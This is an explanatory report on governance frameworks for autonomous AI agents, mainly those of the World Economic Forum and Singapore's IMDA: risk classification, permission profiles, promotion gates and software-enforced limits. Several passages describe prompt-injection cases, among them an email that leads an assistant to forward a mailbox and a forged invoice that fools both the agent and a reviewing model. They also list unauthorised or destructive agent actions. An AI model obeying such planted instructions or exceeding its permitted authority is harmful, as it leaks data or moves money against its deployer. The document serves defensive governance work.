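# Governance and evaluation frameworks for autonomous AI agents

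## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what does governing one involve?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses several steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. If a shop's payment page develops a fault, a chatbot can describe a likely cause, while an agent with access to the shop's code can find the faulty file, rewrite it, run the tests and put the repaired page online. Businesses already use agents for coding, customer service and routine office work. The World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Agents in Action* (2025) cites a survey of executives in which 82% of organisations planned to adopt agents within one to three years.

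Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, checking that it stays within those limits, and naming the people who answer for it. A chatbot's wrong answer has little effect until someone acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by sending a payment it shouldn't have. This is why so much of the guidance on agents is about permissions and approvals.

### The parts of an agent

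The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into several parts. The model is the language model that interprets a request and works out what to do. Instructions, in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Planning is the ability to lay out the steps a task needs, and models mostly acquire it in training. Tools let the agent read files, query databases, make payments or call on another agent. Protocols are shared formats for connecting agents to tools and to one another. The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol for tools in late 2024, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol for links between agents in April 2025.

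IMDA added the remaining two parts, controls and logs, when it revised the framework in May 2026. Controls are access restrictions, filters that check the agent's behaviour, and requirements for human approval. Logs record what the agent did. Because controls count as part of the agent, two agents with the same model but different controls are different agents, and one may be fit for a job that the other is not.

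The parts work in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the request, drafts a plan, and outputs a call to a tool, such as the one that lists the files behind the payment page. The surrounding software checks whether the agent may use that tool, runs it, and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. The loop repeats until the model marks the job as finished or a control stops it. The model only produces output such as text. Other software turns that output into actions, so it can also block them.

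### What counts as one

IMDA says there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent, so it describes common features instead. Agents plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook, *AI Agents in Action*, emphasises delegation, describing an agent as something that people entrust to act on their behalf within limits. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes an AI agent, which perceives and acts with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", which usually means several coordinated agents working for long periods with little supervision.

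IMDA counts a single agent as an agentic AI system, while a lone coding agent would probably fall outside the OECD's use of the term. The disagreement is partly about words, but it could matter to anyone drafting a rule. Further comparison has not settled it. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, the OECD reviewed 18 sources, all of which mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four of which mentioned the data an agent takes in.

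The Forum has become stricter about the minimum a system must do to count as an agent. The first paper in its series, as quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, defines an agent as anything that senses its environment and responds to it, which would include a thermostat. The more useful test in the 2026 playbook is whether people can state the goal and the constraints without specifying every step. If they have scripted every step in advance, the system is automation.

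### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself what to do next, without human direction. Authority is what the agent may do, as its tools and access rights determine; IMDA's word for this is "action-space". A developer can change either and leave the other alone. IMDA illustrates the point with a software engineering agent in four configurations:

| | Little authority | Much authority |
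|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy** | Sees the list of files but needs approval to open one; cannot edit files or reach the web | Browses the web and edits files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure |
| **Much autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to trace a fault; cannot edit anything or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases the result on its own |

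IMDA treats an agent's autonomy as a factor in how likely an error is, and the scope of its actions as a factor in how bad the error would be. An agent that can read everything but edit nothing cannot damage the code, even if it reasons badly. An agent that edits files under supervision could do a good deal of damage, and preventing it depends on a person reading each request carefully or on a well-written procedure.

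An agent's authority covers more than its access rights. The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook includes in it the right to represent an organisation and, where expressly granted, the right to make binding commitments. A customer-service agent whose only tool is email can still promise a refund. Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen as a person would, raise a different problem, because a list of their tools is little guide to what they can do. Such an agent may have only one tool, but can use it to do almost anything a person at a keyboard can.

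Both organisations recommend least privilege, the long-standing security rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. IMDA's example is a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation, so it may not need to search the open web. The two organisations also agree on the split between autonomy and authority. Their agreement on both points is weaker evidence than it looks, because IMDA cites the Forum's 2025 paper for the split and the Forum's playbook cites IMDA.

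### How much is left to a person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user. Their running example is a research agent that helps produce a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and does much of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a document, but acts on its suggestions only with approval. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks, though the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take over the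 work directly. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. At level 5, the user is an observer, with access to the activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

IMDA condenses this to four levels, leaving out the consultant. At its lowest level, a person reviews and approves every action the agent takes, whereas the level 1 operator in the original scale does most of the work themselves.

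Two older phrases also describe human oversight. "Human in the loop" means a person must approve an action before it happens, and "human on the loop" means the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. Neither phrase corresponds exactly to one level, because the arrangement can change from one action to the next. A level 4 agent, for example, may need a person's approval for a large payment but take all other actions with a person on the loop at most.

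Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. This seems right, and it suggests that better models do not automatically bring more autonomy. But their proposed measure of autonomy fits this argument badly. They would rate an agent by the least human help it needs to pass a set of tasks, and assign level 5 if it needs none. An agent designed to run unsupervised, but too weak to pass the tasks alone, would not get the rating its design warrants.

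### The same model, different risks

The harm an AI agent can do depends on its tools as well as its model. Suppose three email assistants use the same model, so they would get the same score in a test of the model alone. The first has no tools and summarises whatever text the user pastes in, the second can read the whole mailbox, and the third can read the mailbox and send messages. An attacker then hides an instruction in an incoming email, a technique known as prompt injection. With the first assistant, the worst result is a misleading summary. The second can access far more private material but has no tool for passing it on. The third might forward all of it to a stranger.

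The 2026 playbook describes risk in agent deployments as "often architectural rather than purely model-driven". The same agent can be safe or dangerous depending on its tools, its memory and the checks before important actions. Memory is a particular concern. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) notes that an assistant that remembers across messages, documents and other software brings together data that organisations used to keep apart, and weak permissions then let a single compromise spread.

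Longer tasks add to the problem because an early error can affect later steps. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little stock based on it. A test of single answers might catch the tendency to invent figures, but it would not show how an invented figure affects the agent's later actions.

Model testing is still useful because many of a company's agents may share one model, and the playbook warns that a weakness in that model can affect all of them at once. The results are a starting point for judging a particular agent, but someone also has to test the assembled system with its real permissions.

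### The harms in view

IMDA sorts the possible damage into five kinds. Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or producing flawed code. Unauthorised actions fall outside what the agent is permitted to do, such as going ahead without an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions can arise when agents choose suppliers, award grants or screen job applicants. In a data breach, an attacker extracts private information through the agent, or the agent discloses it without recognising that it is sensitive. IMDA also counts wrongful changes to data in this category. Disruption of connected systems includes deleting a company's live code or flooding an outside service with requests.

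One event can fall into several of these categories. An agent that deletes live code without permission has made an error, exceeded its authority and disrupted a system. The list covers agents that malfunction or are compromised by attackers, but not owners who use a reliable agent to spread misinformation, a risk that the World Economic Forum's 2025 paper raises. IMDA separately addresses failures that arise between agents, such as pricing agents that converge on higher prices.

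### Evidence, judgement and responsibility

The 2025 paper separates three activities that people often conflate under the word "safety". Evaluation produces evidence about how well an agent performs in conditions like those of its intended use, and where it fails. Risk assessment uses that evidence to judge what harm could follow, how likely it is and how severe. Governance uses that judgement to set limits and safeguards, assign responsibility to named parties, and keep these measures in force over time.

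Suppose a coding agent completes 95 of 100 trial repairs. Measuring that success rate is evaluation. Working out what the five failures would have done to a live payment page is risk assessment. Letting the agent write repairs but not release them, and naming the manager who answers for those that are released, is governance. Governance decisions can't rest on the score alone, because 95% may be excellent for drafting code and unacceptable for moving money. The Forum acknowledges that defining clear thresholds for tolerable risk "remains a central challenge", which leaves a large gap between assessing an agent's risks and deciding what it may do.

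Responsibility falls on at least two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider builds or supplies the model, platform or agent, and the deployer uses an agent. The Forum also uses the term "adopter", which covers buying an agent as well as running it. IMDA divides the supply side into model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the firms that assemble the finished system, and notes that one organisation may fill several of these roles.

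IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. But a deployer that buys an agent depends on the provider to explain how it works and where it fails, so the accountable party may know the least about the agent. Public information is also limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, lists basic questions that lack clear answers, including who develops the most influential agents and in which fields organisations use them.

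Much of the current guidance consists of multi-stakeholder frameworks, to which several kinds of party contribute, such as companies, governments, researchers and civil society. The two most important sets here come from the World Economic Forum and Singapore. The Forum published its white paper on 27 November 2025 and its playbook in May 2026, both with the consultancy Capgemini. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI. Singapore published the revised version on 20 May 2026.

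## How does the World Economic Forum match safeguards to an agent?

In its 2025 white paper, the World Economic Forum asks organisations to match an agent's safeguards to what the agent can do and where it works. The method has four "pillars", starting with classification, which is a structured description of the agent. The other three are evaluation, risk assessment and governance.

Each pillar provides information for the next. Testers use the classification to decide which tasks and tools to test, first in a sandbox and then in a closely watched pilot. Risk assessors then use the classification alongside the test results, so a mistake in the classification affects every later step. If someone gives the agent a new tool, its classification changes and the later steps need repeating.

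### Seven dimensions

Five of the Forum's seven dimensions describe the agent itself. Function is the job it does, such as suggesting code or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Role is how broad that job is. A tax-filing agent is a specialist, while a personal assistant that handles a diary, email and web searches is a generalist. Predictability is whether the same input always produces the same output. The other two of these five, autonomy and authority, range from low to high.

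Use case and environment describe the agent's surroundings. Use case is the field and purpose for which the organisation uses the agent, and environment is how difficult the conditions are. In a simple environment, the agent has complete information, predictable results and no other actors to consider. In a complex one, information is partial, conditions change and other agents affect the outcome. The Forum's example of a complex environment is fraud detection at an online bank, where the agent can see transactions but not the customer's intentions, and fraudsters keep changing their methods.

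In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, an article for the Forum, Larsen turns the dimensions into plain questions. The answers could go on an "agent card", a sort of CV that an organisation reads before it deploys the agent.

This is useful as a checklist because buyers who use it have to ask about an agent's permissions and surroundings as well as the model. The ratings are harder to determine. The Forum classes a robot vacuum cleaner as deterministic, meaning fully repeatable, but also notes that it may take routes nobody specified. Nearly every agent built on a language model would count as non-deterministic, so predictability does little to distinguish these agents from one another.

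Autonomy is a bigger problem because "full autonomy" can mean very different things. The Forum borrows the idea of a graded scale from the car industry, whose levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. The Forum's example of a fully autonomous agent is a customer-service agent that resolves queries using a company's knowledge base, a kind of product that shops already use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale on which full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight or control, and it notes that no such agents are yet in operation.

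### The five-step risk assessment

The Forum adapts its risk assessment from existing standards, and anyone who has kept a risk register would recognise most of it.

The organisation first defines the context by writing down what the agent is for, where the system begins and ends, and which laws apply. It also sets its risk criteria, which are the scales for likelihood and impact and the level of risk it will accept. Next it identifies risks, for example by working through the ways each component could fail, and enters them in a register with their causes and effects. It then analyses each risk by estimating its likelihood and impact from the test results and from the agent's autonomy, authority, predictability and surroundings.

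The fourth step is to evaluate the risks by comparing the estimates with the criteria to decide which risks are tolerable and which need attention first. In the final step, managing the risks, the organisation can avoid a risk by dropping a feature, reduce it with a safeguard, transfer it to another party, such as an insurer, or accept it. Each control needs an owner and evidence that it works.

Inherent risk is the likelihood and impact of a harm before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. The Forum wants organisations to estimate residual risk from evidence such as observed error rates. The two are harder to separate in practice because the Forum also tells analysts to look for existing controls while estimating inherent risk. An analyst who allows for a control in that estimate and again when estimating residual risk has counted it twice.

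The Forum illustrates the process with a self-driving car. Assessors estimate how often a sensor failure would affect the brakes and how bad the injuries would be. They combine the estimates into a score and weight it by the car's autonomy and authority. They then use the risk that remains after safeguards such as duplicate sensors to decide whether the car can go into wider use. The paper gives no numbers for any of these steps, including the weights.

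### Nine safeguards for every agent

Some safeguards apply however low the risk. The Forum lists nine:

| Safeguard | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Access control | Applies least privilege and sets the boundaries of the agent's task |
| Legal and compliance | Assesses the effect on data protection and checks compliance with privacy law |
| Testing and validation | Runs the agent in a sandbox or pilot without live data, filters its inputs and outputs, and commissions outside audits |
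| Monitoring and logging | Logs every action and sets up alerts or dashboards for unusual behaviour |
| Human oversight | Assigns supervision, reviews policy before deployment, and decides what should bring in a supervisor |
| Traceability and identity | Gives each agent a unique identifier and tags its outputs with it |
| Long-term management | Plans how to monitor, update and eventually retire the agent |
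| Trustworthiness and explainability | Adopts tools for interpreting the agent's behaviour and measures of trust in it |
| Manual redundancy | Keeps a procedure for staff to take over critical work |

This minimum is demanding because, read literally, it requires an outside audit of even a low-risk agent, such as one that books meeting rooms. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scoring method from the Responsible AI Institute, lists third-party validation among the controls for its highest risk tier.

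The nine also differ in how easy they are to check. An auditor can see whether an agent has access to a payment tool, but it is much less clear what would count as doing enough about explainability. The Forum also doesn't specify which trust measures it has in mind.

### What "progressive" adds

The Forum describes enhanced controls above the baseline, followed by systemic risk management. Organisations add these as an agent gains autonomy and authority and its environment becomes more complex. Monitoring progresses from basic logs to real-time oversight, with software searching the logs for anomalies. Risk management moves from fixed checklists to models meant to predict failures, and its scope widens from the agent's task to the agent's effects on other systems.

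The Forum recommends a human in the loop where risks are high or the agent is hard to predict. A human on the loop is enough for stable and clearly defined work.

Safeguards can also tighten while an agent is running. In the Forum's example, a personal assistant that drafts messages may later gain the power to send them or to book travel, and each new power calls for more governance. If monitoring detects an anomaly or a policy breach, the controls should reduce the assistant's permissions.

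All this is sensible, but the Forum provides a table only for the baseline. It doesn't list the enhanced controls or state where one level ends and the next begins. Its accounts also differ on at least one point. Larsen includes real-time monitoring in the baseline for all agents, whereas the white paper presents it as something that basic logging develops into. A company would have to decide for itself whether a low-risk agent needs real-time monitoring.

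### An illustrative example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund and, if so, pays it. The example and its figures are made up. The table compares the shop's classification of this agent with the Forum's own classification of a robot vacuum cleaner.

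| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Refund agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Navigates a home and cleans the floors | Decides refund requests and pays them |
| Role | Specialist | Specialist |
| Predictability | Deterministic | Non-deterministic |
| Autonomy | Medium | High: no person reviews each decision |
| Authority | Low | Medium: reads orders and pays refunds, but cannot edit accounts |
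| Use case | Household cleaning | Customer service for an online shop |
| Environment | Moderate | Complex: customers may lie, and attackers may plant instructions in messages |

The shop's risk register includes the risk that a customer talks the agent into paying a refund that isn't due. The shop scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It puts likelihood at 3, because the agent sometimes accepted false stories in trials. It puts impact at 4, because nothing limits the size of a refund and a trick that works once could spread among customers. The inherent risk is 3 × 4 = 12.

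The shop then caps refunds at £50 each and £1,000 a day in total. The payment system enforces both limits, so the agent cannot exceed them even if a customer persuades it to try. The agent is as easy to trick as before, so likelihood stays at 3, but impact falls to 2, and the residual risk is 3 × 2 = 6. That reduction depends on the daily limit, because without it 100 customers using the same trick could collect £50 each, or £5,000 in total.

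The shop keeps a human in the loop for any refund above £50. The agent pays smaller refunds by itself, while a human on the loop watches the daily total and gets an alert if similar claims arrive close together. The shop also applies the rest of the baseline, such as tagging each refund with the agent's identifier and keeping staff who can process refunds if it has to switch the agent off. If the shop later wants to raise the cap, the score of 6 no longer holds and it has to repeat the assessment.

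The Forum leaves the shop to set the threshold that determines whether 6 is low enough. For comparison, the *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023) from RDaSH, an NHS trust in England, uses the same multiplication and grades scores of 4 to 6 as moderate and 8 to 12 as high. By those bands, the cap takes the refund agent from high risk to moderate. But the trust's scales cover matters such as injuries to patients, and a shop might reasonably set different bands.

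The arithmetic is also less precise than it looks, because five-point scales rank harms without measuring them. A fall from 12 to 6 doesn't mean that the shop has halved its expected losses, and the ranking itself can be wrong. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top score for frequency, but the small spill's severity counts as negligible, so it gets a medium rating and the large one gets a high rating. Over a week, however, the small spills add up to about 52 pounds of fuel, roughly five times as much as the large one.

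The shop could make the same error when scoring the refund agent. Wrongly paying £5 to each of 1,000 customers costs more than a single £2,000 mistake, though the single mistake may look worse on a form. This objection applies more to the shop's scoring than to the Forum, which accepts either qualitative or quantitative methods. A shop with good records would do better to estimate its losses in pounds.

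### Would two organisations reach the same answer?

Another shop could follow the Forum's method correctly and classify the same refund agent differently, because the Forum gives no fixed definition of each level, no weights for the dimensions and no scores at which stronger controls become necessary. That shop might rate autonomy as medium because the agent follows a written refund policy, and authority as high because the agent pays out money.

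Stricter rules only partly help to classify agents. Liu and colleagues score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the highest level of autonomy, so a serious risk cannot disappear into an average. Among typical agents, their method rates customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently as high risk, and transaction agents, which handle payments and claims, as medium risk. The refund agent fits both descriptions, so its tier remains unclear.

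The typical transaction agent's medium risk rating looks like a mistake. Under the rubric, agents with full authority to execute transactions score 3, and those that can only read or advise score 1. The typical transaction agent scores 1, even though its purpose is to execute transactions. A 3 would have made it high risk. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative, tell users to assess their own systems rather than rely on the agent type, and acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Still, if the rubric's designers can apply it this way, other users' scores will probably vary at least as much.

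Safeguards also have little effect on the score under their rule. If the refund agent can read regulated personal data, it scores a 3 for data sensitivity and stays in the high-risk tier whatever the shop does about refunds. The Forum's method handles this better because its measure of residual risk falls when the shop adds an effective refund cap.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* uses a numerical threshold but lets each organisation choose its own weights, so the threshold doesn't settle which safeguards an agent needs either.

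Under the method in that 2026 paper, assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, "blast radius" (how far damage could spread) and how quickly its decision rules change. The risk score is a weighted average of the four, and further controls become mandatory at a provisional threshold of 2.5. Suppose the refund agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more risk. A firm that weights the four equally gets 2.25 and can skip the further controls. A firm that gives autonomy and reversibility a weight of 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each, gets 2.7 and must apply them.

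People also disagree when they use the same rubric. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3, using the same published criteria. Their scores matched in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. According to the paper, gaps of one level are unlikely to distort its overall results. The assessors tended to differ when a control was documented but there was no separate evidence of it to inspect. The test was small and covered security controls, not the classification of agents.

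Rating the refund agent's likelihood just one level higher, at 4 instead of 3, would change the outcome, because the residual risk would then be 8, which RDaSH grades as high.

The Forum leaves thresholds to each organisation, which sets its own criteria in the first step of the risk assessment to fit its aims, legal duties and stakeholders. This is defensible, because a £1,000 loss that is trivial for a national retailer could seriously hurt a small shop. The Forum also admits that such thresholds are hard to set.

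But that defence covers only how much risk to accept. An agent's autonomy doesn't depend on the size of the organisation that runs it. The Forum itself argues that classification provides a common basis for comparing agents, which a provider and a buyer lack if they mean different things by "medium autonomy". The Forum could have defined low, medium and high for each dimension, with examples built on language models, and still let every organisation set its own risk tolerance. Without those definitions, the method works best inside a single organisation, where the same people can apply the same scales to every agent and record their reasons.

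The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook keeps to this approach. It sets no fixed risk tiers for agents and tells organisations to map their own tiers to the risk categories and approval thresholds they already use.

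## How is an agent given permission to act, and when is it given more?

A company can usually find out what an agent can do by reading the provider's documentation or trying it out. Deciding what the agent may do in a particular job is harder. An agent that reads invoices could probably pay them too, but someone has to decide whether it may, up to what amount and with whose approval. The World Economic Forum's playbook, published on 26 May 2026, proposes recording these decisions in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP).

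*Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) describes two agents that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of real businesses. Mona runs a café in Stockholm and Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, and both handle pricing, stock and hiring. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its own menu, and Luna struggled to set prices that fitted demand. Duet calls these governance failures, with unclear boundaries and loose objectives. That is only partly convincing, because buying supplies was plainly part of Mona's job, so a list of permissions would have let the order through. But a spending limit would have made the mistake smaller, and an approval step for large orders might have caught it.

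A profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so the same agent could have a loose profile for drafting payment reminders and a strict one for paying suppliers. If several agents work together, the World Economic Forum treats them as a single system with a single profile.

### Does the job need an agent?

Before organisations write a profile, the Forum wants them to ask whether people can script every step of the job in advance, however complicated it is. The same test separates agents from automation. People can write a script for an invoice that matches a purchase order exactly, and ordinary software will follow it more predictably than an agent. An agent becomes useful when suppliers quote the wrong order number or bill for half a delivery, and someone has to search through emails to work out what happened.

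For a first project, the Forum recommends work where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and where staff already agree on what a good result looks like. Employees may also build their own agents, which need a profile once they connect to company systems, work across teams or take actions with serious consequences.

### What the profile contains

The profile has seven sections. The right-hand column of this table gives a short, made-up example for a furniture maker's invoice-paying agent.

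| Section | What it records | Invoice agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its limits and the owner of the deployment | Pays suppliers' invoices; does not negotiate prices or add suppliers. Owner: head of accounts |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and countries involved | Reads the invoice inbox, purchase orders and delivery records; UK suppliers only |
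| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, may do on conditions, and may not do | Permitted: pay matched invoices up to £500. Conditional: pay matched invoices above £500 and up to £5,000, with a clerk's approval. Prohibited: pay more than £5,000 or change bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How the surrounding system enforces those limits | The payment system rejects unapproved accounts, payments above the limits and any total over £10,000 a day |
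| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The evidence needed for release, and for more authority later | Release: no wrong payments in a trial on 500 old invoices, including forgeries and duplicates. Promotion gate: see below |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent has done, what went wrong and what has changed | Software logs every payment; an accountant checks 50 a week |
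| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they must look at it again | Head of accounts and finance risk manager; review every six months, or after a wrong payment, a new tool or a new model |

### Three phases and their gates

Each phase ends in a phase gate, a set of requirements the team must meet before moving on. In the first phase, design and assessment, the deployer defines the job and its setting, and engineers design the controls. The risk owner, who accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf, then assigns a risk tier. The team settles the agent's authority next, because the tier determines how much the agent can start with. To pass the gate, the team must complete sections A to E as a design, with a technical control in section D for every limit in section C, and get approval from both the deployment owner and the risk owner.

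The second phase is preparation and deployment. Engineers build the controls and check that the agent can't bypass them in normal operation. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, and staff practise pausing it, withdrawing its access and taking over its work. At the gate, the test results must meet the thresholds for the agent's risk tier, and monitoring and incident handling must be running. The deployment owner and the risk owner sign again, and security or compliance staff also sign if the tier requires it.

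Some deployers will struggle to meet these requirements for reasons outside their control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for only 20 of its 30 products. Four products that run autonomously had none, and some business platforms can only stop all of a customer's agents at once.

The last phase, monitoring and improvement, continues for as long as the agent runs, so the conditions of its gate must hold throughout. Staff must be able to reconstruct any consequential event from the logs, hold reviews on schedule and record every material change. The deployment owner or a delegated operations owner manages the agent from day to day. Any expansion of the agent's authority requires new evidence and new signatures. When the company retires the agent, it must revoke the agent's access and hand its tasks to a person or another system.

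A team that sets deployment thresholds in the first phase, before testing the agent in the second, can't quietly lower them to suit the results. The playbook is inconsistent about when to set them. Its summary table requires the thresholds in the first phase, but its completion test for section E requires only a risk tier, initial limits and a level of assurance that will shape the thresholds later. Companies would do better to follow the table.

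### Permissions, consequential events and spending

Section C starts from least privilege and sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The agent may take a permitted action by itself and a conditional one only after passing a checkpoint.

The section also contains a register of consequential events, which are outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational effect. For each one, the register records why it is consequential, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and where unresolved cases go. The invoice agent's register would include payments above £500. The bank may not be able to recover the money, so a clerk approves each payment beforehand, and the head of accounts decides any case the clerk is unsure about.

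The Forum also counts customer-facing interactions as consequential. Read literally, this means every reply from a customer-service agent needs a checkpoint. That is workable only because a checkpoint can be an automatic rule, such as one that blocks replies offering refunds above a set amount.

Spending limits cover the cost of running the agent as well as the payments it makes. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill for model use without paying any suppliers. The Forum suggests caps on total spending, cost per task and the rate of use. The furniture maker might add a £50 daily limit on model costs to its £10,000 daily limit on payments.

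### Why software should enforce the critical limits

The playbook says a critical boundary must not depend solely on AI-based oversight. A company could instruct the agent never to pay an unapproved account, or have a second model review each payment, but prompt injection could defeat either safeguard. For example, a forged invoice could contain hidden text stating that a manager has approved the supplier's new bank account. The agent and the reviewing model might both accept this, especially if they use the same underlying model.

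A structural control is a limit that the surrounding software enforces, whatever the model outputs. For example, a payment system can reject a payment to any account that isn't on an approved list, without reading the invoice. AI review is still useful for questions that a fixed rule can't answer, such as whether an invoice looks unusual for the supplier. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes "hard" controls, which block an action or send it to a person, from "soft" controls, which allow for context.

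The basic machinery for this already exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists products from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI that define the form a tool call must take, and in some cases enforce it. But the deployer still has to write the rules about money, and it is easy to leave gaps in them. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, gives three sample rules for a bank's payments agent:

- The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a known payee if the fraud-risk score is below 0.7 and other checks are clear.
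- It must refer the payment to a person if, among other triggers, the score is 0.7 or higher or a new payee would receive £1,000 or more.
- It must not pay if, for example, the customer fails an identity check or there is a sanctions match.

None of these rules covers a low-risk payment of £5,000 to a known payee, but they are only a selection, and the full set may cover it. The software should refuse any payment that no rule expressly allows.

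### Earning more authority, and losing it

A promotion gate is a rule that sets what evidence an agent needs before it gets more autonomy or authority. The Forum wants test results and stable performance in live use, but gives no figures. A gate for the invoice agent might read as follows.

*Illustrative promotion gate: the agent may pay matched invoices of up to £2,000 without approval after it has recommended payment on 1,000 consecutive invoices between £500 and £2,000, over at least 90 days, and an accountant who checked each invoice without seeing the recommendation found no payment that the company did not owe.*

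The evidence comes from invoices in the range that the new permission would cover. A perfect record on £50 invoices would be weaker evidence, because larger invoices may have more complicated terms and attract more fraud. The accountant works without seeing the recommendation, because someone who has seen it may just agree with it.

If an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 invoices. The company's record of 1,000 error-free invoices is therefore compatible with about three wrong payments per 1,000, or up to £6,000 at £2,000 each. The risk owner has to decide whether that is acceptable. The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, which may not hold if a fraudster learns of the new limit and starts sending invoices for £1,900.

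Authority should also shrink when performance gets worse. The playbook's triggers for re-authorisation include incidents, drift in the agent's behaviour, and changes to its scope, setting, tools, authority or risk tier. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that raised an agent's authority after three good readings in a row and cut it at once if its readiness score fell by more than 0.1 in one step. The rule responded to a sudden decline immediately, two steps sooner than a rule that raised and cut authority equally slowly. However, drift is easy to miss if the trigger responds only to sudden changes.

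The result reversed when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps. The fast-cutting rule then left authority too high for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 for the slower rule. The scores were simulated, but the weakness follows from the rule itself, which never lowers authority if each drop is small enough. The furniture maker could avoid this by setting a minimum accuracy as well as watching for sudden drops.

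A change of model should be a trigger too, but the playbook doesn't list it as one. It treats swapping models as an improvement and leaves the team to judge whether the change affects the agent's mandate. A new model can behave differently even if every permission stays the same, and the existing test results come from the old system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is stricter about agents that keep learning, and holds that they should not take certain consequential actions under an authorisation given to an earlier version.

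### How the profile differs from a model, system or agent card

Model cards, system cards and agent cards describe AI systems, but they don't give an agent permission to do anything in a particular company. A model card describes a trained model, including its test results and known limitations. A system card describes an application built on a model, including its risks and safeguards. An agent card describes an agent's components, tools and interfaces.

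Agent cards are the easiest to mistake for an authorisation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a card under the Agent2Agent protocol as a file that identifies an agent and lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A card for the invoice agent might list "pays invoices" as a skill, but the £500 limit would be in the furniture maker's profile.

The profile still depends on these descriptions, because a deployer needs to know how an agent behaves before deciding what to allow. The descriptions are often missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found agent-specific system cards for only 4 of 30 products, and no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries.

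### Is it worth the paperwork?

The playbook's summary table has 17 steps, each with an owner, completion criteria and required evidence. A company with 50 deployments would have to work through them 50 times. The Forum says organisations should scale the detail to the risk, which is reasonable, but the playbook doesn't specify which entries a company can skip for a low-risk agent. A company could start by keeping sections A, C and D for every agent and shortening the rest for low-risk ones.

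The Forum also expects profiles to become machine-readable, so that software can enforce the rules and show what changed between versions. Mavračić already proposes a format for this, with a program that rejects incomplete files. A machine-readable profile would save work and stay in line with the running system, but companies would still have to choose the limits. One company could cap an agent's payments at £500 and another could cap the same agent's at £50,000, and both profiles would be complete, so a complete profile doesn't prove to a customer or insurer that the limits are sensible.

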